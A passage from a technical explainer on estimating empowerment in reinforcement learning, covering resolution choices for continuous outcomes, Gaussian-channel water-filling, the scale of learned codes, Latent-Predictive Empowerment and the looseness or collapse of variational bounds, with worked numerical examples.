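It is obvious whether two outcomes differ when they are states of a lamp or cells in a grid. But positions, speeds and camera images vary continuously, so someone has to decide how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, and the empowerment value depends on that choice. When a model uses a learned representation instead of the original state, training determines which outcomes count as different, often without anyone checking the result.

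### Why continuous outcomes need a resolution

Suppose an agent can push a cart to any point on a rail 1 meter long. A sensor that distinguishes positions 1 centimeter apart gives 100 outcomes and an empowerment of 6.64 bits. A sensor that distinguishes positions 1 millimeter apart gives 9.97 bits. Each tenfold improvement adds 3.32 bits, so with a perfect sensor and no noise the empowerment is infinite. It is also infinite on a rail a thousandth as long, so the value can't show which rail offers more control.

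If a program considers only a finite number of action sequences, its empowerment estimate is instead capped at the logarithm of that number. In a deterministic simulation with continuous states, hardly any two of the 125 three-step sequences from the grid example would end in exactly the same state, so the empowerment is $\log_2 125 \approx 6.97$ bits almost everywhere. An agent stuck in a corner that can move only very slightly gets the same score as one on an open floor. On the grid itself, the value is 4.64 bits because many sequences end in the same cell.

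Sorting outcomes into bins lowers the empowerment estimate but creates borders that don't exist in the world. Suppose the bins are 1 meter wide and the agent can step 20 cm to the left or right. From the middle of a bin, both steps end in the same bin, so the estimate is 0. From a border, they end in different bins, so the estimate is 1 bit. An agent that maximizes the estimate will therefore move to a border, even though the floor is the same everywhere.

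Noise avoids both problems because it makes nearby outcomes overlap without a sharp border. In a physical system, this noise comes from the motors and sensors. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives the capacity for linear systems with Gaussian noise and incomplete observations. In their analysis, only the recent part of the control signal contributes much to the capacity, and the result depends on a time constant of the system.

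A deterministic simulation has no noise of its own, so the researcher has to add some. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, argues that the amount doesn't affect which state comes out highest. For a single real-valued outcome with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$, it gives the capacity as

$$\max_{\omega} h(S' \mid s) - \ln\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

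where $h$ is the differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. The noise appears only in the second term, which is the same in every state.

The formula is an approximation, which is good when the noise is small compared with the range of outcomes. The argument also fails if the agent controls more directions in some states than in others. Suppose one state lets the agent move a cart along the 1-meter rail, and another lets it move a puck anywhere on a plate of 5 by 5 cm:

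| Resolution | Rail, 100 cm | Plate, 5 × 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 6.64 bits | 4.64 bits |
| 1 mm | 9.97 bits | 11.29 bits |

The rail has more empowerment than the plate at the coarse resolution and less at the fine one, and both rankings are correct for their resolution. The true capacity $C(s)$ of a noiseless continuous world is therefore meaningful only for a fixed resolution, and an estimator that uses a different one makes a model error.

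### Empowerment from a matrix

If the noise is Gaussian and the outcome depends linearly on the actions, the capacity follows from a short matrix calculation. Earlier researchers had used this calculation with known dynamics. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, learned the matrix from images instead, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, developed the approach into a method called Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment. The assumed channel is

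$$s' = G(s)\,a + \eta$$

where $a$ is a whole action sequence and $\eta$ is the noise. The matrix $G(s)$ may change from state to state in any way. Only the effect of the actions from a given state has to be linear. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Fit the matrix.** The agent records starting states, action sequences and the states they led to. A neural network takes a starting state and returns a matrix, and training reduces the squared distance between $G(s)a$ and the recorded outcome.
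2. **Find the independent directions.** A singular value decomposition pairs directions in the space of actions with directions in the space of outcomes. An action of size 1 along the $i$-th action direction moves the outcome by $\sigma_i$ along its partner and has no effect in the other directions. The number $\sigma_i$ is the singular value, or gain.
3. **Limit the actions.** Arbitrarily large actions would swamp any noise and make the capacity infinite, so the method caps their total variance, called the power $P$. If direction $i$ receives power $p_i$ and the noise variance is $N$, the capacity is

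$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum p_i \le P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i^2\, p_i}{N}\right)$$

4. **Divide the power.** The best division is $p_i = \max(\mu - N/\sigma_i^2,\ 0)$, with the level $\mu$ chosen so that the powers add up to $P$. This is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor is lowest where the gain is highest, and the water collects there first.

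For example, let the gains be 2 and 1, with $N = 1$ and $P = 1$. The floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A level of 1.125 allocates all the power, 0.875 to the first direction and 0.125 to the second. The capacity is then 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 bits for an equal split. If the total power were 0.75 or less, the second direction would get no power.

With one direction and a gain of 1, the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+P/N)$, the standard capacity of a Gaussian channel, which *Probing Capacity* (2010) also uses. The gain is squared because doubling every displacement quadruples its variance. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) writes the covariance of the final state as $F\Sigma F^\top + \Sigma_\epsilon$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the actions and $F$ plays the role of $G$. The gains are squared here too, because $F$ appears twice.

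Zhao and colleagues print the formula with $\sigma_i p_i$, without the square or the noise variance. This changes the values, and it can also change the ranking of states, but only when there are several directions. For example, with $P = 2$ and $N = 1$, the standard formula gives 2.45 bits for a state that has one direction with a gain of 3.8, and 2.32 bits for a state that has two directions with gains of 2. The printed formula gives 1.55 and 1.58 bits, which reverses the ranking.

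Water-filling finds the exact maximum for a given matrix, so there is no bound gap and no need for imagined samples. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting estimator unbiased, but that holds only if the real channel is linear and has the assumed noise. Otherwise, all of the error comes from the model, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

The noise assumption is easy to get wrong because training with squared error fits the average outcome and ignores the scatter around it. Suppose a boat's commands can shift its position by about 1 meter, both in a harbor and on the open sea. Waves scatter the position by 0.1 meters in the harbor and by 1 meter at sea. The true empowerment is 3.33 bits in the harbor and 0.5 bits at sea. With an assumed scatter of 1 meter, the estimate is 0.5 bits in both places. With an assumed scatter of 0.1 meters, it is 3.33 bits in both, which is 2.83 bits too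 high at sea.

### How the scale of a learned code changes the estimate

Images don't respond linearly to actions, so Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a learned code in both papers. One encoder network turns each observation into a short vector, another does the same for each action sequence, and the matrix connects the two. The 2019 paper fixes the noise in this code at a variance of 1 in every direction.

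The units of the code have no physical meaning, but the estimate depends on them because the noise is fixed. Suppose the code is a single number, the agent's actions vary it with a variance of 1, and the assumed noise also has a variance of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1, and the estimate is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits. Now suppose a second encoder, for the same environment, produces the same code multiplied by ten. The variance due to the actions is now 100 while the noise variance is still 1, so the estimate rises to $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 101 \approx 3.33$ bits.

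The estimate changes only because the method adds its noise after stretching the code. Real noise enters before the encoder, so stretching the code would stretch the noise as well, and the ratio would still be 1. Rescaling an outcome invertibly doesn't change mutual information.

Training doesn't reliably determine the scale. The loss in the 2020 paper combines the decoders' error in reconstructing observations and actions from their codes with the matrix's error in predicting the code of the final state. Shrinking the observation code tenfold cuts the squared prediction error a hundredfold, and the decoder can compensate by scaling the code back up. Smaller codes therefore reduce the loss, and they also lower the empowerment estimate.

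The loss does not determine the scale of the action code. If the encoder multiplies every action code by ten and the matrix divides its entries by ten, the predictions stay the same, and so does the loss once the decoder has adjusted. But the power limit on the action code hasn't changed, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 100. Two networks with identical losses can therefore give the same state empowerment estimates of 3.33 bits and 0.5 bits. The 2019 paper adds regularization to keep the codes in a structured range, which limits the drift in scale but makes the estimate depend on the regularizer.

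Stretching matters most to an agent that seeks empowerment when the encoder stretches some regions more than others. Suppose two rooms offer the same control, but the code for the second is three times as spread out. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 in the first room and 9 in the second, the estimates are 0.5 and 1.66 bits, and the agent will prefer the second room even though it offers no more control. An encoder trained to reproduce images tends to stretch its code unevenly in this way, because its loss is summed over pixels. Moving a large box changes more pixels than switching on a small lamp, so the box is likely to take up more of the code, however important the lamp is.

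One remedy is to measure the noise in the code instead of assuming it, by repeating the same actions from the same state, encoding the executed outcomes, and using their covariance as $\Sigma_\epsilon$. Any stretching by the encoder then affects both signal and noise. In a deterministic simulator, every repetition would give the same outcome, so the researcher still has to choose a resolution. It is safer to choose it in physical units, such as millimeters, and add the noise before encoding.

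### The 2020 tests

In 2020, the Gaussian-channel method was better than existing variational methods at keeping simple simulated systems stable. Zhao and colleagues compared it mainly with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues, and rewarded the agents only with estimated empowerment.

| Task | Gaussian-channel method | Variational methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a box, best at the center | Succeeded | Both succeeded |
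| Pendulum, from angle and speed | Consistently balanced upright | Neither did so consistently |
| Pendulum, from images of 64 × 64 pixels | Swung up and balanced | Mohamed and Rezende's did not rate the upright position highly |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a 64-step horizon | Stayed standing | Not compared; a random policy fell over |

The researchers also mapped the estimates over all states of the ball and the pendulum, and added two skill-discovery methods to the comparison. All five methods produced the right map for the ball. For the pendulum, only the Gaussian-channel method and Karl and colleagues' method came close to the reference solution, and Karl and colleagues' method still did not reliably lead to a policy that balanced the pendulum. Zhao and colleagues describe their map as smoother and more discerning, which may have helped the learner.

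The reference solution somewhat favors the Gaussian-channel method because it rests on the same assumptions about linearity and noise. The researchers derived it by linearizing the pendulum's known equations over three time steps and adding Gaussian noise. Agreement with it therefore shows that the network learned a good matrix, but gives little evidence about whether the assumptions suit the pendulum.

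The stability test used 10 random seeds for each method and compared the spread of the average estimate. The Gaussian-channel method settled faster and varied less. The spread had to be measured as a relative standard deviation because the methods returned values on different scales, and the maps were normalized too. These tests therefore cover the shape and repeatability of the estimates but not their size in bits, and networks trained with different seeds can agree closely on a wrong value.

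The earlier paper included a test with walls, in which a ball moves through a box with two narrow tunnels. The estimates were lower in the corners and inside the tunnels than in the open, as they should be. Because the matrix depends on the starting state, the method can represent a wall's effect on nearby states, even though it treats the effect of actions at each state as linear.

### Distinctions that a code drops or adds

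Like a world model, a learned code can merge states that differ. In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) extend Capdepuy's rule about merged states to agents that never see the full state. They prove that no encoder has a higher average empowerment than one that keeps a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that predicts the next observation for any action as well as the full observation does.

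Their example is an agent in a square room whose encoder gives every position the same code. The agent might start anywhere, so "move right" and "move down" lead to scattered, overlapping positions, and the skills become hard to tell apart. The agent also has to use the same skills everywhere. In the bottom right corner it would do better with skills that go up and left, but it cannot choose them because the code doesn't show where it is.

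The theorem makes empowerment a reasonable objective for training an encoder, because merging states that matter never increases it. But this depends on measuring the outcome in observations and using the code only for the starting point. If the outcome were also measured in the code, and the code's noise were fixed, the encoder could raise the estimate without limit by stretching the code.

A code for outcomes can also contain information that is not about the world. Many world models are recurrent, meaning they update an internal state from each observation and action, so that state can store a record of the actions. On the dead panel, a recurrent model that stores the last button pressed has a different internal state after each of the four presses. Treating that state as the outcome gives an empowerment estimate of 2 bits, even though the buttons do nothing.

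An encoder that receives only the real final state can't cause this error, because a code computed from an outcome carries no more information about the action than the outcome itself does (the data processing inequality). This limit doesn't apply to codes that a model predicts from the action.

### Latent-Predictive Empowerment

Latent-Predictive Empowerment, the method that Levy and colleagues proposed in the 2024 paper with the four-room experiment, predicts codes from actions and includes a penalty for this problem. It avoids learning a full simulator, which would have to predict every pixel. It trains two networks instead. A latent model predicts a code $l$ from the starting state and the action sequence, and a state encoder produces a distribution over codes from the real final state $s'$. The score of a skill set is

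$$J = I(Z;L) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(l \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(l \mid s')\big)\right]$$

where $Z$ is the skill, $L$ is the predicted code and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution matches the first. In practice, a variational bound, which the next section explains, replaces $I(Z;L)$.

The information term is highest when the latent model gives every action sequence its own code, even if the sequences all end in the same state. The second term, a divergence, penalizes codes that can't be inferred from the real final state. If two sequences end in the same state, the state encoder can't distinguish their codes, so it must spread its probability over both, which increases the divergence.

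The panels show how the two terms balance. Let each skill press one button, and let the latent model assign each button its own code:

| Panel | Information term | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Miswired, uniform pressing | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

On the dead and random panels, the final state carries no information about the button, so the encoder does best by giving each code a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. In all four cases, the score equals the true mutual information.

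When each skill is one fixed action sequence, the terms containing $p(l \mid s,a)$ cancel, and the score becomes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(l \mid s')}{p(l)}\right]$$

The average score can't exceed the information that the code and the real final state share. Because the code comes from the action alone, the average score also can't exceed the information that the action and the final state share. Stretching the code changes both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't change the score. However, the average must be over outcomes from executing the skills in question.

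In practice, the method takes most outcomes from a store of past transitions. For action sequences not in the store, it uses a network to estimate the penalty. New actions can therefore raise the score before the agent has tried them. Levy and colleagues consider this useful for exploration, since the agent then executes the new actions and can drop them if they don't produce new outcomes.

They justify the objective differently, by proving that it has the same best skill set as the true mutual information under two assumptions. The first is that a final state can identify a skill only up to some limit of precision. The second is that some skill set reaches that limit for all its skills with a penalty of zero. They consider the second assumption more realistic for small sets of skills. With a large set, counting redundant skills as distinct may raise the objective by more than the added penalty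 lowers it. They therefore train a new latent model solely to match the state encoder before they decide how large the set should be.

In the experiments, they compared the method with Skillset Empowerment, an algorithm that needs a simulator. One version had the true simulator. Another had a latent model trained with BYOL-Explore, in which the state encoder is a slowly updated average of the latent model. The table gives the information that the finished skills carried about the final state, averaged over five seeds:

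| Environment | Latent-Predictive Empowerment | True simulator | BYOL-Explore model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 6.5 nats | 5.1 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Four rooms, with an object | 8.6 nats | 8.7 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Changing background | 4.2 nats | 3.5 nats | 0.8 nats |
| Changing background, with an object | 6.5 nats | 6.0 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Mountain car | 6.1 nats | 6.1 nats | 4.4 nats |

The version with a learned simulator, covered in the previous section, also fell far short in the random environments with an object. A value of 8.6 nats corresponds to about 5,400 perfectly distinguishable skills, and 1.6 nats to about five. Levy and colleagues attribute the weak results of the BYOL-Explore version to its state encoder. The encoder's training doesn't push different final states towards different codes, so whether the encoder separates them depends largely on its random starting weights.

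These results show that a latent model can train large skill sets without a simulator, but they again describe the finished skills and not the accuracy of the score $J$ during training. The environments were simple, with two to eight underlying dimensions, and each skill lasted 5 or 10 actions. Each skill fixes its action sequence in advance and can't react to what happens along the way. Levy and colleagues name this as the main limitation because it confines the method to short horizons.

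The method still needs a scale at which outcomes count as different. The mountain car environment is deterministic, so an unrestricted set of skills could carry unlimited information. The skill policy limits this information by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, and the user chooses the standard deviation. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth could in principle raise the estimate by as much as 2.3 nats for each dimension the agent controls. The estimate of 6.1 nats therefore depends on both the car and the chosen noise level.

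### High empowerment with little effect on reward

Levy and colleagues (2025) argue that loose bounds on the mutual information caused earlier failures to learn large skill sets with empowerment in continuous worlds, and their results support this. Other researchers have argued that empowerment cannot produce large skill sets in these worlds, and have turned to objectives that reward skills for ending far apart. However, a large skill set is not necessarily useful. Ji and colleagues examined how much an agent gains from its skills when it learns of a reward only after acquiring them and then picks the best skill for that reward.

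They prove that in worlds with finitely many states, the expected return of the best skill is at least about half the information that the skills carry, in nats. The result assumes that each state's reward is drawn at random, independently and with mean zero, and that the variances are scaled so that splitting a state in two makes no difference.

This is only a lower bound, and a state with more empowerment can still be worse for adaptation. In one of their examples, the agent can reach either of two end states with certainty, which gives 1 bit. In another, it can aim at any of three end states and hits its target with probability 23/30, which gives 0.57 bits. Under their reward distribution, the best skill has an expected return of 0.80 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

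The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of $K$ skills moves the agent in one step to its own end state, where it stays. All the end states lie within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The final state is observed at a random time, and with probability $1-\gamma$ the agent is still at the start, which reveals nothing about the skill. The information between the skill and the final state is therefore $\gamma \log K$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases.

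The rewards in this result are 1-Lipschitz, so they change by at most one unit per unit of distance. No two end states are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$, however many skills there are.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a radius of 1 mm and about a million skills, the empowerment is 19 bits. If distance is in meters, the choice of skill changes the expected reward by at most 0.0019. Another state might offer only two skills, which lead to points 2 meters apart. Its empowerment is 0.95 bits, but the choice of skill can change the expected reward by as much as 1.9. An agent that maximizes empowerment would choose the first state.

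The result shows that such worlds exist, not that they are common. It requires smooth rewards and an observer who can distinguish end states however close together they are. The values are exact, so the agent would make the same choice even with a perfect world model, a tight bound and unlimited samples.

If the position of the end state in the example had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the skills within the 1-mm ball could carry at most about 0.007 bits in each direction, and the second state would have higher empowerment. Noise makes information depend on distance, but the researcher has to choose the scale. The right scale depends on which differences will affect later rewards, and empowerment was meant to work without that knowledge.

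## Variational bounds that are loose, collapse or bound the wrong quantity

Even with a good model and a sensible resolution, an agent still has to compute how much information its actions carry. Blahut-Arimoto needs the outcome distribution of every action, and the matrix method needs a linear channel. Most other methods train a decoder to infer the action or skill from the outcome, and score the agent by how well the decoder does. The average score is a lower bound on the information only when the average runs over the right outcomes and actions, which it usually doesn't inside a learned world model.

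### Deriving the bound

The bound takes its name from David Barber and Felix Agakov, who published it in 2003. It starts from the mutual information written in terms of actions. If the agent draws $a$ from the source $\omega$ and the world returns $s'$, then

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid s,s')}{\omega(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Here $p(a \mid s,s')$ is the true posterior, the probability that the agent took action $a$ given the outcome. Computing it requires the outcome probabilities of all the actions, so a decoder $q$ takes its place:

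$$I_q(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(a \mid s,s')}{\omega(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the source:

$$I - I_q = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid s,s')}{q(a \mid s,s')}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,q(a \mid s,s')\big)\right]$$

The gap is therefore the average divergence of the decoder from the true posterior. A divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that average is at most 1. So $I_q \le I$, with equality when the decoder matches the posterior. (Zhao and colleagues give the correct identity but print the inequality after it the wrong way round, as if the score were an upper bound.)

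Suppose the agent presses all four buttons of the working panel equally often, and its decoder gives the correct button a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The score is $\log_2(0.7/0.25)$, or 1.49 bits. The divergence is $-\log_2 0.7$, or 0.51 bits, and the two add up to the true 2 bits.

The bound is attractive because the world's transition probabilities appear in it only as weights in an average. An agent can estimate that average by acting and recording what happens, without knowing the probabilities. For a fixed source, raising the bound is also ordinary supervised learning, because the decoder just learns to predict the recorded actions.

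### Two ways to train the source

Mohamed and Rezende brought the bound to empowerment in 2015. They trained the decoder on recent experience and then looked for the best source for that decoder. Maximizing over the source alone can be ill-posed. In Gaussian models, for instance, the variance can grow without limit. They therefore constrained the source's entropy, which introduces a constant $\beta$. The best source and the resulting value are

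$$\omega^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the average of $\ln q(a \mid s,s')$ over the outcomes of action $a$, and $Z(s)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta u(s,a)}$ over all actions. With $\beta = 1$ and an exact decoder, this is the Blahut-Arimoto update. On the working panel $u$ is 0 for every button, so $Z$ is 4 and the value is 2 bits. On the dead panel the decoder can do no better than one quarter for each button, so $Z$ is 1 and the value is 0.

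Other values of $\beta$ change the estimates. With $\beta = 2$, the same formula gives 1 bit for the working panel and −1 bit for the dead one. The difference between the two is still correct, but neither value equals that panel's information in bits.

For long action sequences, the sum $Z(s)$ has too many terms to compute, so Mohamed and Rezende trained a network by least squares to approximate its logarithm and used the network's output as the empowerment estimate. Because the fitted value can be above or below $\log Z(s)$, the estimate approximates a lower bound but may not be one itself.

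In small static worlds, the learned estimates worked well. The experiments compared exact five-step empowerment with estimates learned from 20 × 20 pixel images of grid environments with at most 400 states. The maps of high and low empowerment matched. In a world with two rooms, the regression line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.083 nats, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. (The paper also gives a correlation coefficient of 1.00, but an $R^2$ of 0.90 implies about 0.95. The 1.00 seems to be the slope.) At this $R^2$, the scatter around the line is about a third as large as the spread of the true values. The estimates are accurate enough to find the doorways, where empowerment is highest, but they could easily rank two neighboring cells in the wrong order.

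Karl and colleagues objected to how this method trains the source. If the outcomes come from a fixed record of experience, the decoder's average score doesn't change when the source changes. Only the entropy term changes, so training pushes the source towards choosing every action equally often. On the miswired panel, where three buttons light the same lamp, a uniform source carries 0.81 bits and the best source carries 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende restored the link between source and decoder through their least-squares fit.

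Karl and colleagues restored it by sampling actions from the current source, passing them through the dynamics, scoring the results with the decoder, and propagating gradients back through all three steps. This requires differentiable dynamics, which the real world doesn't provide, so they learned a model wherever they did not have the equations. Sampling this way repaired the source, but it also replaced executed outcomes with imagined ones.

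The pendulum experiment used known equations, and the other experiments used learned models. A ball in a box moved away from the walls, where it would lose control over one direction. A simulated two-legged robot learned to keep its balance. Four balls sharing a box, each measuring its surroundings with 40 laser beams, moved closer together because the laser readings change more when another ball is near, but they avoided collisions. The finished policies were run in the real simulators, so the learned models evidently ranked states well enough for these tasks. The tests covered only behavior, so they don't show how close the empowerment estimates were to the true values in bits.

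### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

A world model predicts outcomes from actions, so it is tempting to skip the decoder and use those predictions directly. Mutual information is symmetric, and one can also write it as the average of $\log p(s' \mid s,a)/p(s' \mid s)$, where the denominator is the overall distribution of outcomes, called the marginal. Replace the numerator with a model $\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)$ and the denominator with some distribution $r(s' \mid s)$, and keep averaging over executed outcomes:

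$$I_{\text{fwd}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)}{r(s' \mid s)}\right]$$

Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by the two true distributions splits this into three parts:

$$I_{\text{fwd}} = I - \mathbb{E}_a\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s' \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s' \mid s)\,\|\,r(s' \mid s)\big)$$

Errors in the outcome model lower the score, and errors in the marginal raise it. Whether the score is a lower bound depends on where the marginal comes from.

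If $r$ is the model's own mixture, $\sum_b \omega(b \mid s)\,\hat{p}(s' \mid s,b)$, the score is always a lower bound. By Bayes' rule, $\omega(a \mid s)\,\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)/r(s' \mid s)$ is then a probability distribution over actions given the outcome, so it is a decoder. The forward score is that decoder's Barber-Agakov score, so the same proof applies. Bateman and colleagues use a score of this form to test world models.

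If a separate network supplies the marginal, its errors need not match those of the outcome model. On the random panel, suppose the outcome model is perfect and gives each lamp a probability of one quarter, but the marginal network gives the first lamp 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The score is 0.62 bits, even though the buttons control nothing and every outcome in the average really happened. Such an error could easily arise in training. A marginal network that has learned mostly from one part of the world will fit poorly when the agent moves elsewhere, and the agent then gets a higher score just for moving.

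Using the model's own mixture requires summing over all actions or skills. Averaging over a few random ones is cheaper but can inflate the score. Take the working panel, and a model that gives each button's own lamp a probability of 0.97 and each other lamp 0.01. If a single randomly drawn button stands in for the whole mixture, the average score is 4.95 bits, on a panel where 2 bits is the maximum. (Contrastive estimators, which the next section covers, avoid this by always including the true action in the sample.)

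### When the outcomes are imagined

The bound holds for any channel, as long as the outcomes in the average come from that channel. If they come from a learned model, the bound holds for the model's channel but not necessarily for the real environment's.

Suppose an agent has learned its world model on working panels and then meets a dead panel that looks the same. The model predicts that each button will light its own lamp. The agent samples imagined outcomes, trains a decoder on them, and the decoder soon identifies every button. The score is $\log_2(1/0.25)$, or 2 bits. Every line of the derivation is correct, and the gap is zero. The "lower bound" is 2 bits and the agent's real empowerment is 0. What the derivation gives is

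$$I_q^{\text{model}}(s) \le \hat{C}(s)$$

and it is silent about the true capacity $C(s)$.

Improving the decoder makes this estimate worse. The score is 1 bit when the decoder gives the correct button a probability of 0.5, 1.85 bits at 0.9, and 2 bits at 1. The score rises and then settles, which looks like successful training. More imagined samples don't help, since they come from the same wrong channel.

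An agent that knew how wrong its model could be would be able to repair the guarantee. The continuity bound from the discussion of model error limits how far the information can differ between two channels. If the model is wrong by at most $d$ in total variation for every action, then

$$C(s) \ge I_q^{\text{model}}(s) - \big[\,d\log(A-1) + h(d)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, for $d$ up to $1-1/A$. With four buttons and $d = 0.01$, subtracting 0.10 bits gives a valid lower bound on real control. On the dead panel the model is wrong every time and the only safe deduction is the full 2 bits. The catch, as before, is that $d$ has to hold at the state in question and for every action, not just on average over a dataset.

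The proof of the bound still holds when outcomes come from actions the agent has executed, but the agent must then visit a state and act there before it can score that state. Even with executed outcomes, the guarantee is easy to lose in two ways.

One mistake is to score the decoder on its own training data. Suppose the dead panel had a screen that showed ten random bits after each press. There are 1,024 possible patterns, so nearly every pattern in a record of 40 presses would be unique, and a large network could memorize which button went with each. Its score on those 40 presses would be close to 2 bits, but the memorized associations are worthless on new presses, where a confident decoder would score far below 0, like the memorized model of the random panel. The derivation assumes that $q$ is fixed before the outcomes arrive, so the score has to be computed on outcomes that were not used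 to train the decoder.

The other is to mix actions from one source with the probabilities of another. Many algorithms store experience and reuse it after the source has changed. If the stored actions came from $\omega_{\text{old}}$ and the formula divides by the current $\omega$, the score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\log \frac{q(a \mid s,s')}{\omega(a \mid s)}\right] = I_q^{\text{old}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\omega\big)$$

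The added divergence is unrelated to control. Suppose the agent used to press only button 1 on the dead panel, and its current source is uniform. The decoder learns to always predict button 1, which is correct for the recorded data. The score is 2 bits even though the panel is dead. This happens even with executed outcomes and a decoder that makes no mistakes. Dividing by the probabilities of the source that produced the data removes the error.

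### A gap that differs between states

When the guarantee does hold, the estimate can only be too low. This is still a problem for an agent that seeks empowerment, because the size of the error will vary from place to place. Suppose the agent has just discovered a working panel, and its decoder there gives the correct button a probability of only 0.4, so the score is 0.68 bits. At the miswired panel, which the agent has known for a long time, the decoder is perfect and the score is 1 bit, so the agent stays with the worse panel.

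The form of the decoder can also make the gap uneven. Karl and colleagues used a Gaussian, which has one peak, for both the source and the decoder. Suppose an agent drives a heater with a current between −1 and 1 ampere. The heat depends on the size of the current, not its direction, and a sensor measures the size with a typical error of 0.01. If all currents are equally likely, the outcome carries about 4.6 bits. But every reading fits two currents, one positive and one negative, and the best Gaussian decoder is centered on zero and wide enough to cover both, which gives a bound of only about 0.4 bits. If the source used only positive currents, the outcome would still carry 4.6 bits and the decoder would have a single peak to fit. Joint training may reach this solution, though if the source starts out symmetric around zero, nothing initially favors one side.

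Some methods use a fixed decoder instead of training one. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the code $z$ is a goal state, and the agent gets more reward the closer it ends to that goal. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) point out in *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment* that this is equivalent to using a fixed decoder, such as a Gaussian of constant width around the final state. A fixed decoder can't collapse, and its bound can be nearly exact in deterministic worlds but very loose in stochastic ones.

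For example, suppose the goals are points on a 1-meter rail and the decoder assumes a typical miss of 1 cm. Where the agent does miss by about 1 cm, the score is about 4.6 bits, which is nearly the true value. Where wind makes it miss by 5 cm, the goals still carry about 2.3 bits, but the score is −12.7 bits, so the agent will avoid the windy stretch as if it had no control there. The user must also choose the space of goals by hand. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) warns that the bound may be loose if this space is too small, which yields too few skills, or too large, which yields many redundant ones.

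### Collapse and the penalty on unfamiliar outcomes

With skills, the policy and the decoder learn from each other. If the $N$ codes are equally likely, the reward for a skill $z$ that ends in $s'$ is $\log q(z \mid s') + \log N$. At the start of training, all the skills lead to much the same outcomes, so the decoder does best by ignoring the outcome and giving every code a probability of $1/N$. The reward is then zero whatever the agent does, so the policy has no reason to make its skills differ, and the decoder has nothing to learn. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) calls this a dead loop. For a working panel whose true value is 2 bits, a collapsed policy and decoder give an estimate of 0 bits, which is a valid lower bound but is the same as the result for a dead panel.

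A milder version of this problem persists after the skills have begun to separate. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* that the decoder learns only from states the agent has already visited. When a skill reaches a new state, the decoder has no basis for identifying the skill, so the reward is low even if no other skill could have ended there.

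With 128 codes, the highest possible reward is 7 bits. If the decoder gives every code equal probability in a new state, the reward is 0. If it extrapolates badly and gives 99 percent to one wrong code, with the rest spread evenly, the reward is −6.6 bits. An agent that earns 4 or 5 bits from familiar states therefore gets less reward when it explores, although exploring is the only way to learn more skills. Repeated visits to the new state would train the decoder and raise the reward, but the agent has learned to avoid that state.

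The researchers tested this in a grid world called Four Rooms, with 104 cells. The agent starts in one corner and has 20 steps, enough to reach all but one cell, so the largest possible number of distinct skills is 103. They measured the effective number of skills as 2 raised to the average reward in bits:

| Method | Effective skills | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 103 | 6.7 |
| Standard reward | At most 30 | At most 4.9 |
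| With disagreement bonus, best runs | About 90 | About 6.5 |

Agents with the standard reward barely left the first room. The policy's values and the decoder were both stored in tables, so limited network capacity can't explain this. The averages come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

The bonus in the last row separates two reasons for a decoder to be unsure. The researchers trained several decoders and added this term to the reward:

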